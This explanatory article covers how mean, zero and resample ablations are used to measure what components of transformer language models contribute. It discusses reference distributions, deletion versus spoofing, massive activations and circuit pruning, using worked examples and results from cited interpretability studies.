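# Mean ablation and principal-component ablation of neural network components

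## What an ablation measures and why the replacement value matters

Ablation is a way to find out what a part of a trained neural network contributes to the network's behaviour. A researcher overwrites the part's output while the network runs and compares the resulting predictions with those of the untouched network. If the predictions get much worse, the part probably mattered, and if they hardly change, it probably didn't, at least on the inputs the researcher tried.

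The result of overwriting a component's output depends on what replaces it. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output. Principal-component ablation is less drastic because it replaces the output with its average only in some directions and keeps the variation in others. Researchers use both methods mainly on transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, and a transformer's structure explains most of the difficulty in choosing a replacement.

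### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, the vector has 768 entries. Each layer then adds to the token's vector, which is called the residual stream. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and most interpretability work still uses it.

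Two kinds of parts do the adding. An attention head takes information from the streams of the current and earlier tokens, mixes it, and adds the mixture to the current token's stream. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each token separately. It expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, the neurons, passes each through a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the stream's width. For one layer of the network:

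stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of all its heads + output of its MLP

The MLP reads the stream after the heads have written to it. Applying the formula layer by layer shows that the final stream is the token's starting vector plus everything that every head and MLP wrote. A last step converts that sum into probabilities for the next token. Each head can be treated as a separate part, although textbooks usually present the heads of a layer as a single block whose results pass through one shared matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into one piece per head gives the same sum.

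A component is any part of a network whose output a researcher can overwrite, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Its activation is the vector it outputs on a given input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, studied all 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models of roughly two to four billion parameters, each with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

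To ablate a component, one runs the model normally up to that point, substitutes the replacement value for the component's output, and recomputes everything later from the altered residual stream. Each component adds its output to this shared stream, so any later component may depend on that output.

### No value means "absent"

Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so the obvious way to remove one is zero ablation, which replaces its activation with the zero vector.

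Setting a component's output to zero can mislead because training fitted the rest of the network to a sum that included the component's usual output. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) relays an example from the researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds 100 to the stream on every input. Later layers will have adjusted to the 100, so setting the head to zero could badly damage the model. The head would then seem important, even though its output carries no information about the input. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) distrust zeros for this reason in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a hidden constant.

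Components also rescale the stream before reading it. In Li and Janson's simplified description, they divide it by its own length. Removing a large constant changes that length, which changes the strength of every other component's contribution after rescaling.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to write something. The exception is a network trained with dropout, which sets random parts of the network to zero during training. Li and Janson observe that if dropout were applied to the components in question, the model would learn to treat a zero as "no information here". They don't recommend retraining a model for this purpose. Retraining would produce a different model from the one under study, and probably one that spreads each job over many components in case some are zeroed, which makes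 the jobs harder to locate.

The choice of replacement value matters more in some experiments than in others. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin removed the components that a scoring method had credited with a prediction. The prediction changed in 81 percent of cases with zeros as the replacement, 74 percent with averages and 75 percent with activations from another input. Oskin then kept those components and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with averages and 3 percent with activations from another input. Oskin's explanation is that most of what this model writes lowers the score of the token it ends up predicting, and zeroing the other components removes that effect. The 33 percent figure therefore overstates how well the remaining components support the prediction on their own.

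Zero is not always the most damaging replacement. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) warned that a replacement far outside a unit's normal range would severely harm performance by itself, and then found that zeros did significantly less damage than averages in image-recognition networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Mean, variance and principal components

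If we run a model on a few thousand inputs and record one component's activation each time, we can plot each activation as a point. If an activation has three numbers, the plot is three-dimensional. We can't draw the plot for 768 numbers, but the same geometry applies. The inputs we use are the reference distribution, and different inputs would give different points.

Together the dots form a cloud, and the mean is its centre. The variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the dots from the centre, measured only in that direction. A cloud of activations might be shaped like a surfboard, long, fairly wide and thin. Its first principal component is the direction of its length, where the variance is greatest. The second is the direction of its width, at right angles to the length, and the third is the direction of its thickness.

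The usual replacements are easy to place in this picture:

- Zero ablation moves every dot to the origin, which may lie nowhere near the cloud.
- Mean ablation moves every dot to the centre.
- Resample ablation moves each dot to where another dot sits, drawn at random.
- Projection onto the first principal component squeezes the surfboard to a line. Each dot keeps its place along the length and takes the centre's position in every other direction.

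An activation is thus the mean plus a deviation that depends on the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to distinguish zero ablation, which removes both parts, from mean ablation, which removes only the deviation. Mean ablation of Nanda's head would replace 100 with 100 and show no damage, which is the right result if the question is whether the head carries information about the input.

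The information that mean ablation removes depends on the reference distribution. Wang and colleagues describe a head that outputs a person's name. Averaging its activation over sentences with different names removes the information about which name appeared but keeps the information that a name belongs there, because that was true of every sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a model completing "The Colosseum is in" might track that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing an activation can disturb any of this information, whereas replacing it with an average over English sentences about landmarks mostly preserves the information about the language and the kind of statement.

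### The ablation gap

The ablation gap puts a number on the damage:

ablation gap = loss of the ablated model − loss of the intact model

The loss measures how bad the predictions are, averaged over a set of inputs. The researcher has to state both the inputs and the target predictions. Two choices of target are common.

The loss can compare a model's predictions with the truth or with the intact model's predictions. For a language model, the truth is the token that actually came next in the text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. When the comparison is with the intact model's predictions, the loss is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, multiply the intact model's probability for each possible token by the logarithm of the ratio of the intact to the ablated probability, then add up the results. The KL divergence is zero if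 the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise, so the intact model has a loss of zero and the gap between the two models' losses is the ablated model's loss.

The sign of the loss gap can depend on whether the loss is measured against the correct token or the intact model's predictions. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the intact model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. After an ablation, that probability rises to 0.7. Measured against the correct token, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.36 (in natural logarithms), so the gap is −0.15 and the component looks harmful. Measured against the intact model's predictions, the gap is +0.02 because the predictions changed.

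Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody. The right next word is "Mary". They scored the model by its logit difference, the raw score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. For two heads, replacing their direct contribution to the output with one computed on a sentence with other names greatly raised this difference, which means the heads were favoring the wrong name over the right one. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging saves the model from heavy losses when it is wrong.

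Li and Janson use the intact model's predictions as their standard, partly because of such heads. If components were scored against the true continuation, a researcher could choose a subset that beats the full model on a task just by leaving out the components that hedge, and that subset would be a poor description of what the model does. Li and Janson also use the model's predictions because they assign a probability to every possible continuation, while a text shows only one. Each input therefore yields more information, and fewer inputs are needed.

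Measuring the gap against the intact model counts any change in its predictions as damage. Li and Janson imagine a model that works out a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise, which alters its predictions but on average makes them neither better nor worse. Ablating the source of the noise produces a gap against the intact model but none against the truth. The intact model is the better standard for explaining this particular model, because the noise is part of what needs explaining. If the aim is only to understand how the task gets done, the truth is the better standard, and the model's predictions may be a poor substitute for it. Li and Janson point out that larger models beat GPT-2's loss by more than 1, which puts GPT-2 at least that far from the true probabilities.

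### Deletion and spoofing

A large gap does not necessarily mean that the model needed the information in the component, because the replacement itself can do harm. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which is the harm from losing information about the input, from spoofing, which is the harm from a replacement that brings in information that is false or contradicts the rest of the stream.

Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs, x and x′, and two labels. It relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. It outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on x and (0, 1) on x′. The loss is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

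If the component's information is removed and nothing misleading replaces it, a model that handles the removal sensibly should output (0.5, 0.5), because it has no basis for preferring either label. The loss on both x and x′ is then 1 × log(1/0.5) = log 2, or about 0.69, and is entirely due to deletion.

If the model runs on x with the component's activation taken from x′, everything downstream proceeds as if the input were x′, and the output is (0, 1), which is completely certain and wrong. The loss is 1 × log(1/0), which is infinite. Resample ablation would make this substitution about half the time, so its average loss would also be infinite. Since a random draw, like a fixed constant, carries no information about the current input, the increase in loss from 0.69 to infinity is due entirely to spoofing.

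In this case the model behaves as it would on some other legitimate input. Spoofing can also leave it in a state that no input would produce. Suppose a model is processing an English sentence and one head's activation is replaced with one from a French sentence, while the rest of the stream still reflects English. Later components then receive a combination that never occurred in training, so training did not ensure that they respond to it sensibly. A constant can have the same effect. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that where zero is a highly unusual value for a component, setting its output to zero can send a strong and peculiar signal to the components that read it. In the example of the head that always adds 100, zeroing deletes no information about the input, so any damage is entirely due to spoofing.

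If two replacements both ignore the current input, whether they are fixed constants or random draws, they delete the same information about that input: everything the activation carried. So if one gives a larger gap, the excess must come from spoofing. Li and Janson conclude that the best estimate of the gap due to deletion is the smallest gap that any constant can achieve, and they call the search for that constant optimal ablation. Even optimal ablation may leave some spoofing. There may be no value of the component that makes the classifier output (0.5, 0.5), and Li and Janson accept that in a real model every available value may convey at least a little false information.

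### A component with three numbers

We can compare replacements exactly in an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a component's activation has three numbers, x1, x2 and x3. The first is always 10, the second is either 3 or −3, and the third is either 1 or −1. The reference distribution consists of the four possible activations, all equally likely.

The rest of the model computes a single output from the activation:

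y = x1 + 2·x3

| x1 | x2 | x3 | y in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 10 | −3 | 1 | 12 |
| 10 | −3 | −1 | 8 |

Here x1 corresponds to Nanda's constant. It always adds 10 to the output and carries no information about the input. The rest of the model ignores x2, which varies the most. All the information that reaches y is in x3, which varies much less.

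Damage in this example is the mean squared change in y between the intact and ablated models, taken over the four activations. Measuring it requires no labels because the ablated model's output is compared with the intact model's output. In this example y is a linear function of the activation, whereas the later layers of a transformer are not linear, and this difference affects the results.

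## Computing a mean and running a mean ablation

To mean-ablate the three-number component, we replace its activation with the mean of its four possible activations, (10, 0, 0). The model then outputs y = 10 + 2·0 = 10 on every input. The intact model outputs 12 or 8, so every output changes by 2 and the mean squared change is 4. All of this change comes from losing x3, since the mean keeps x1 and the output doesn't depend on x2.

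In a real network, the researcher chooses the reference inputs, records and averages the component's activations on them, replaces its activations with that average on a set of evaluation inputs, and measures the ablation gap. Each step involves choices, which vary considerably between studies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier ablation and patching studies and found that no two matched in every respect.

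### Choosing the reference inputs

Suppose the reference distribution in the example had contained only the two activations with x3 = 1. The mean would be (10, 0, 1), and the ablated model would always output 12. On inputs where x3 = 1, the damage would be 0, whereas the original replacement, (10, 0, 0), does damage of 4. The narrower mean keeps x3 = 1 because every reference input has that value, so ablating with it can only detect how the component helps the model distinguish those inputs from one another.

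The indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small has to finish the sentence about Mary and John, shows why the choice of reference distribution matters. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Each prompt contains two names, one of them twice, and the right answer is the name that occurs once. A mean over these prompts would still give the model some help, even though they seem like the natural reference distribution. Every prompt repeats a name, so if a head's output signals a repeated name, the mean would contain that signal.

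Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over counterfactual prompts, which use the same templates but three unrelated names. In one such prompt, Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi buys flowers for somebody. No name occurs twice, so the mean no longer contains the signal. It still contains the contribution of the template's grammar, which both kinds of prompt share.

| Information the component's output might carry | Mean over general text | Mean over task prompts | Mean over counterfactual prompts |
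|---|---|---|---|
| Which names are in the sentence | removed | removed | removed |
| That one name occurs twice | removed | kept | removed |
| That a name belongs in this position | removed | kept | kept |

With the counterfactual mean, the ablation gap measures how much a component helps the model pick the right name, given that the model already has the grammar of the sentence. With a general-text mean, it measures everything the component does on these prompts but not on text in general. A head that only tracks grammar could therefore correctly score low on the first measure and high on the second.

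When the aim is a complete account of how a model does a task, there is a good argument for computing the mean over general text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, studied small models trained on Python code. In one task, the prompt creates a variable as either a set or a string, and the model must later follow the variable's name with the operation that suits its type. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the type. If a component's replacement activation comes from the other prompt in the pair, it still carries the correct variable name, so the parts of the model that copy the name forward seem to do nothing. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that such replacements made good scores easy to get but produced unsatisfying circuits (a circuit is a subset of a network's parts that is supposed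 to carry out a task). A mean over the training data also removes the variable name, so the circuit has to include the parts that copy it.

Computing means over general text is also less work, because the same means can be used for every task, while counterfactual prompts have to be designed for each one. Li and Janson object that this design is subjective and that suitable prompts may be difficult or impossible to construct for some tasks, especially more general behaviours.

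### Recording and averaging the activations

An attention head's last step multiplies a short vector by a matrix to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. A researcher can average before or after this step and get the same result, because matrix multiplication is linear. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of heads that take over when others fail, averages before the multiplication.

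For a neuron, it matters whether we record before or after its nonlinear function. Suppose the function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Inputs of −1 and 1 give outputs of 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Averaging the inputs first gives 0, which the function leaves at 0. We want the average of what the neuron passes on, which is 0.5, so Gao and colleagues record each neuron after its nonlinear function.

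The researcher then has to decide whether to use the same mean at every token position or a separate one for each. Let a(i, t) be the activation on prompt i at token t, for N prompts of T tokens each:

pooled mean = sum of a(i, t) over all prompts and tokens ÷ (N × T)

mean at position t = sum of a(i, t) over all prompts ÷ N

A position-specific mean keeps what is constant at that position, which is useful only if the position has the same role in every prompt. The fifth token might be a verb in one of Wang and colleagues' templates and a conjunction in another, so they averaged each template separately. The replacement therefore still carries a little information about the input, namely which template it follows. They did this deliberately because they wanted to leave the template's grammar unchanged.

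Averaging by position across prompts of unequal length requires a rule for matching positions. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares arithmetic problems written as symbols, text and code, and counts positions backwards from the final token, where the model must produce the answer. In free text, a given position has no fixed role, so one mean pooled over all positions is the simpler choice. Gao and colleagues hold each ablated component at its mean over the training data, for every token and prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also pools, over all tokens of 96 indirect-object prompts, so its means mix grammatical roles that Wang and colleagues kept separate.

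The first token can distort a pooled mean. A head there has no earlier tokens to read, and in many trained transformers some activations at that position are far larger than anywhere else. If a component outputs 100 at the first token and 1 at each of the next nine, the pooled mean is 10.9, a value the component never produces. Substituting this mean would multiply the component's output about elevenfold at nine of the ten positions, and the resulting damage would come from the inflated values rather than from lost information. In a text of 256 tokens with the same pattern, the pooled mean would be about 1.4, so the distortion is worst for short prompts. Leaving the first token out of both the average and the ablation, or giving it its own mean, avoids the problem.

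The measured damage also depends on the number of reference inputs. If we average n randomly drawn activations in the three-number example, the mean of x1 is exact, but the mean of x3 will usually miss 0 slightly. On fresh inputs the expected damage is 4 + 4/n, which is 4.5 for eight activations and 4.03 for 128. If we instead measure the damage on the same n activations we averaged, we expect 4 − 4/n, or 3.5 for eight, because each activation has pulled the mean towards itself. Reusing the reference inputs for evaluation therefore makes a component look less important than it is.

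*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) guards against this on the indirect-object task. It takes its means from 128 counterfactual prompts and excludes duplicates between these and the evaluation prompts. If the means are specific to a template, 128 prompts spread evenly over Wang and colleagues' 15 templates would leave only eight or nine for each mean.

### Overwriting one component or several

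Miller and colleagues describe a finer intervention than overwriting a component's output for every later component. Only one chosen later component receives the mean, and all the others receive the true activation. This isolates the connection between the two components and has fewer side effects, but it is generally harder to implement and takes more computation.

The researcher can also overwrite a component at only some tokens. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies how models track which objects are in which boxes. To test a proposed circuit, it averages each head's output over 500 examples and writes the averages into all heads outside the circuit, except at tokens treated as essential, such as the object, the box's label and the last token. Since the outside heads stay intact at those tokens, the test can't show whether they contribute there.

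Ablating components one at a time can give a different answer from ablating them together. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the indirect-object task after they mean-ablated any single MLP layer except the first, but not after they ablated all the later MLP layers together. The model can do without any one of these layers while it has the others, so adding up the performance gaps from the individual ablations would have badly underestimated the layers' joint effect.

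Wang and colleagues identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and they expected the model to fail without them. But ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, because other heads that don't normally copy the name did so instead. This is called self-repair, and Wang and colleagues guess that it comes from the use of dropout in training.

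Self-repair makes backup heads hard to find by ablating one head at a time, because a backup head contributes little while the main heads are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares how well different scores identify the known backups, using the probability that a backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. This probability is 0.75 when heads are ranked by mean-ablating each one alone, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It is at least 0.94 when the ranking takes account of other heads' ablation.

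Researchers often keep a proposed circuit and ablate everything else. Wang and colleagues kept 26 heads at the token positions where they thought each head mattered, which is 1.1 percent of all combinations of head and position. They replaced the other head outputs with counterfactual means, and 87 percent of the logit difference remained. However, they left all the MLP layers intact, so that figure includes the MLPs' contribution. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* ablates the MLP neurons outside the circuit but leaves every attention head intact, so its results include the heads' contribution.

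### Measuring the gap and its sampling error

Some prompts are much harder than others. To avoid confusing this variation with the effect of the ablation, the researcher should run the original and ablated models on the same inputs and take the difference in loss for each one. The ablation gap is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of inputs. With 400 prompts, an average difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.3/20 = 0.015. A 95 percent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.08, so the gap is probably real. If we had tested each model on a separate set of 400 prompts whose losses have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error would have been about 0.14, and the same gap would have been too small to distinguish from noise. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent,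 so on long texts it is safer to average the differences within each text first and use the number of texts, rather than tokens, as the sample size.

This error covers only the choice of evaluation inputs. The mean also comes from a sample, and the simplest way to see how much the choice of sample matters is to repeat the experiment with new reference inputs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* does this with four random draws of prompts and reports a score of 0.753 ± 0.008 for single mean ablations.

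The choice of evaluation inputs can bias the result. The box-tracking study evaluates its circuits on 100 examples that the full model answers correctly. A circuit can't exceed the full model's accuracy on these examples, so the test misses any case where removing a component would fix one of the full model's mistakes.

For circuits, researchers usually report a fraction instead of a raw gap. The arithmetic study uses

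faithfulness = (circuit's score − floor) ÷ (intact model's score − floor)

where the score measures support for the correct answer and the floor is the score after mean ablation of every head and neuron. If the intact model scores 10, the floor is 2 and the circuit scores 8, faithfulness is 6/8, or 75 percent. The floor depends on the reference distribution. With means that already contain part of the answer, the floor rises, and the same score of 8 becomes a smaller fraction of a smaller range. Two faithfulness percentages are therefore hard to compare unless both studies used the same kind of mean.

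### A small gap in the affine-recurrence model

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* draws a strong conclusion from a small increase in error. It studies a three-layer transformer, with eight heads per layer, trained to continue sequences of vectors. Each vector is the previous one times a fixed number, plus a fixed offset, and the model must infer both from the sequence. The study replaced the outputs of the heads in the middle layer (layer 1, counting from zero) with their means over 1,000 samples. The mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The study concluded that the heads' outputs "do not depend significantly on their inputs" and that the heads are comparatively less useful.

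The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow. In the three-number example, x2 varies with the input, yet replacing it with its mean does no damage. A small gap suggests that the later layers make little use of the variation in a component's output, or can manage without it. To check whether the output varies, the researcher can compute the variance of the 1,000 activations already recorded. If it is tiny compared with the squared length of the mean, the heads' output is close to constant.

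The study also cites the apparently low rank of one head's weight matrix as evidence that the head adds a constant. Low rank limits the head to writing along a few directions, but even a head limited to one direction can write a different amount along it for each input.

The claim that the heads are less useful has better support. The study scaled its sequences so that the longest vector in each has a length between 1 and 2. Each vector has 40 coordinates, so the longest one has an average squared coordinate between 0.025 and 0.1. If the study's error is also an average over coordinates, as is usual, then the error of 0.0002 after the ablation is less than 1 percent of this, and the model still predicts well without whatever the ablation removed. The reported error did double, but the figures are rounded to one digit, so the actual ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 5, and the study gives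 no sampling error.

A comparison with another ablation would have helped, like the one Gao and colleagues provide for a similar claim. In one of their models, a number that a head uses to decide which tokens to read from appeared to be the same on every input. Fixing it at a constant raised the model's loss on its training data by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The model clearly uses the number, and a constant preserves most of its effect on the loss.

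### Pruning a network down to a circuit

A component that outputs the same vector on every input only adds a constant, or bias, to the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses this to make models smaller. After a mean ablation, it deletes the component's weights and keeps only its mean output. In GPT-2 small, 768 numbers can replace a head's 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, not counting biases.

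García-Carrasco and colleagues start at the last layer and work backwards. They mean-ablate one component at a time and measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones. If the increase is below a threshold, they remove the component permanently and run the next test on the reduced model. This catches some of the joint effects that single ablations miss, because they may test a backup head after removing the heads it backs up. However, testing the components in a different order could leave a different circuit. They report reducing the number of parameters by up to 83 percent.

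Gao and colleagues prune much more finely, using transformers they train for this purpose. Most of the weights are zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They look for the smallest circuit that can do each of 20 simple Python tasks. Every neuron and every number that a layer reads or writes has an on/off switch, and switching it off fixes it at its mean over the training data. An optimiser adjusts all the switches together to lower both the task loss and the number of parts left on. The target loss is 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the correct token.

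By this measure, the sparse models' circuits are about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss on the training data. The circuit that determines whether a string should end in a single or double quotation mark has 12 parts and 9 connections. When Gao and colleagues instead ablated only the circuit, performance collapsed. The pruned models tended to be badly calibrated, so the procedure rescales and shifts their final scores before measuring the loss. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

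They also concede that replacing parts with their mean is a lenient test. A stricter test would let each supposedly irrelevant part take any value it had on the training data, and this was much harder for their early circuits to pass. They argue that freezing parts at unusual values should hurt a model far more often than it helps, so mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are.

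That seems right for parts chosen in advance, but less so for a search over thousands of switches, because the optimiser will pick out the rare combinations that happen to help. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, gives reason to worry about this. It applies the pruning method to an absurd task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's in sentences where the next word should be "he" or "she". The method found a circuit with about 30 parts and over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for the sensible version of the task.

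The replication had switched from means to zeros by then because zeros usually gave much smaller circuits. The absurd circuit is therefore not direct evidence against mean ablation. The author later suspected that means would have given more faithful circuits, though matching a pronoun to a name would have taken around 100 parts. The loss alone doesn't show which of the two circuits is closer to what the model does. Running the absurd task again with means would at least show whether the search can exploit them in the same way.

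## Whether the mean is the right constant

Zero ablation of the three-number component changes the model's output far more than mean ablation does. It makes the model output 0 instead of 12 or 8, so the mean squared change is (144 + 64)/2 = 104, compared with 4 for mean ablation. The extra 100 comes from the constant x1 = 10.

### The cost of losing a constant

The damage splits in this way whenever the output is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Call the weights w, the activation x and its mean μ, and let w·x stand for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In the example w = (1, 0, 2). If we replace x with a constant a, the output changes by w·a − w·x, and

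mean squared change = (w·a − w·μ)² + variance of w·x

For the two replacements this gives:

zero ablation: (w·μ)² + variance of w·x = 10² + 4 = 104

mean ablation: variance of w·x = 4

The variance term comes from losing the information in the activation, so it is the same for every constant. The other term depends on how far the constant's contribution is from the average contribution. It is zero for the mean, so no constant does better, but some others do equally well. For example, (0, 0, 5) and (10, 1000, 0) both give an output of 10, even though both are far from any real activations.

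If x1 were 1,000 on every input, zero ablation would produce a squared change of 1,000,004, and mean ablation would still produce 4. Mean ablation can't detect a constant contribution, however much the model depends on it, so it can't show whether the model could do without the component's output. Subtracting the mean-ablation result from the zero-ablation result gives the effect of removing the constant, but this split is exact only for a linear model and squared changes.

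### Massive activations

Some large language models contain numbers that come close to this extreme case. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. On a short sentence, the stream holds about 40,000 numbers after each layer. Their typical size is 0.2, but up to four of them are in the hundreds or thousands. These large numbers always sit in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and hardly change until layer 30. They also vary little between texts. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

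Sun and colleagues overwrote these numbers in the layer where they first appear, either with zeros or with each number's mean over 100 texts, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The targets are single entries of the stream rather than the whole output of a head or an MLP, but the two constants can be compared in the same way. The table gives the perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

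| Model | Replacement | Wikipedia text | Web text | Books | Accuracy on five question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | zeros | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | means | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | zeros | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | means | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

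For the larger model on Wikipedia text, ablating with zeros gave an ablation gap of about 7.1, while ablating with means gave a gap of 0 to the precision reported. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized entries did no harm, so the damage isn't a general effect of writing a few zeros into the stream.

This is probably because later attention heads attend mostly to the tokens with massive activations. The heads copy nearly the same values from those tokens everywhere in the text, so these values work like a fixed bias added to the heads' output. When Sun and colleagues trained a model whose heads had explicit biases, it didn't develop massive activations.

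This was a result about two closely related models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on 18 models and found massive activations in 17. They used one mean for the first token and another for all later tokens, because the values at the first token are on a very different scale. In six models, zeros pushed the perplexity on Wikipedia text into the thousands or far beyond. In three others it rose to between 10 and 25 times its original value. In the remaining eight, which include GPT-2, it rose by 11 percent at most or didn't rise at all. A selection:

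| Model | Intact | Zeros | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Mean ablation gives the same result for Gemma-7B, which can't work without its constants, as for Phi-4, which hardly needs them. Owen and colleagues looked for another way to tell such models apart and found only a weak one. Setting massive activations to zero tends to do more harm in models where they rise sharply in the first few layers, stay level and drop sharply at the end. Gemma-7B doesn't fit this pattern, so finding out whether a model depends on a constant still requires removing it.

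Almost all of the damage in Gemma-7B is spoofing rather than deletion, since substituting the means removes the same information and does no harm. A researcher who wants to measure deletion is right to leave out the damage from spoofing. But it would be odd to conclude that the model doesn't depend on the numbers, and people often use "importance" loosely enough to suggest that it doesn't.

### A study that preferred zeros

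*Thinking Sparks!* looks for attention heads that become active when a language model is trained to reason at length. It tests whether these heads matter by setting the outputs of groups of them to zero while the model solves competition problems. It uses zeros rather than means because, in a pilot, mean ablation hardly distinguished five "reasoning" heads from five heads that had been active before this training. Mean-ablating either group lowered the score on one set of mathematics problems from about 60 to about 50.

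The study's explanation is that a good reference distribution is hard to build for this kind of task. Prompts and solutions vary in length, subject and how far the reasoning has progressed, so a mean taken at the 500th token, for example, mixes activations from very different situations. This difficulty is real, but it doesn't show that zero ablation answers the same question better. The two groups may carry equally useful information, in which case a method that finds no difference between them is working properly. Zero ablation can also separate two groups for an irrelevant reason. In the linear model, two components with the same variance and different means have the same gap under mean ablation but different gaps under zero ablation, only because their means differ.

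The results with zeros are also mixed. In the smaller of the two main models, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, from 30.0 to 26.6, while zeroing the older heads left it at 30.0. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the difference is about one problem. On the pilot problems, zeroing the older heads lowered the score more, from 66.2 to 53.0, compared with 59.0 for the reasoning heads. Zeroing a third group, the heads that the model uses for trivia questions, reduced every score to zero. Mean-ablating that group would help show whether the model had lost information or a constant like the ones in Gemma-7B.

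*Thinking Sparks!* calls zero ablation an intentionally aggressive test and treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. Using zeros is defensible for this limited claim. It would be less defensible if the only reason for choosing zeros were that they produced a difference.

### How the mean can do more harm than zero

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that means were harsher replacements than zeros in image-recognition networks, whereas zero has looked harsher so far. As more units of an 11-layer network were replaced, accuracy fell faster with means than with zeros, even though the study computed a separate mean for each position in the image. The study doesn't explain why.

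The networks use ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and this suggests an explanation. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' ears. It outputs 10 on the one image in ten that contains an ear and 0 on the other nine. Its mean is 1, a value it never produces. Now suppose that the next layers only use whether the unit is on at all. They turn an input x into

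f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. With zero as the replacement, f is right on nine images out of ten. With the mean, f(1) = 1 on every image, so the network behaves as though there were an ear in all of them. The mean squared change is 0.1 for zero and 0.9 for the mean.

If the next layers simply passed the unit's output on, the mean would win again, though narrowly:

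| Replacement | Damage if the next layers pass x on unchanged | Damage if they compute f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 0.1 |
| Mean (1) | 9 | 0.9 |
| Random draw from the unit's own values | 18 | 0.18 |
| Best constant | 9 | 0.09 |

The harm grows when many units are ablated at once, as they were in the experiment. With 100 units like the ear detector, each for a different feature, about 10 are on for a typical image. Replacing all 100 with their means turns each one slightly on, and after f the network gets 100 features at full strength, whereas zeros would turn them all off.

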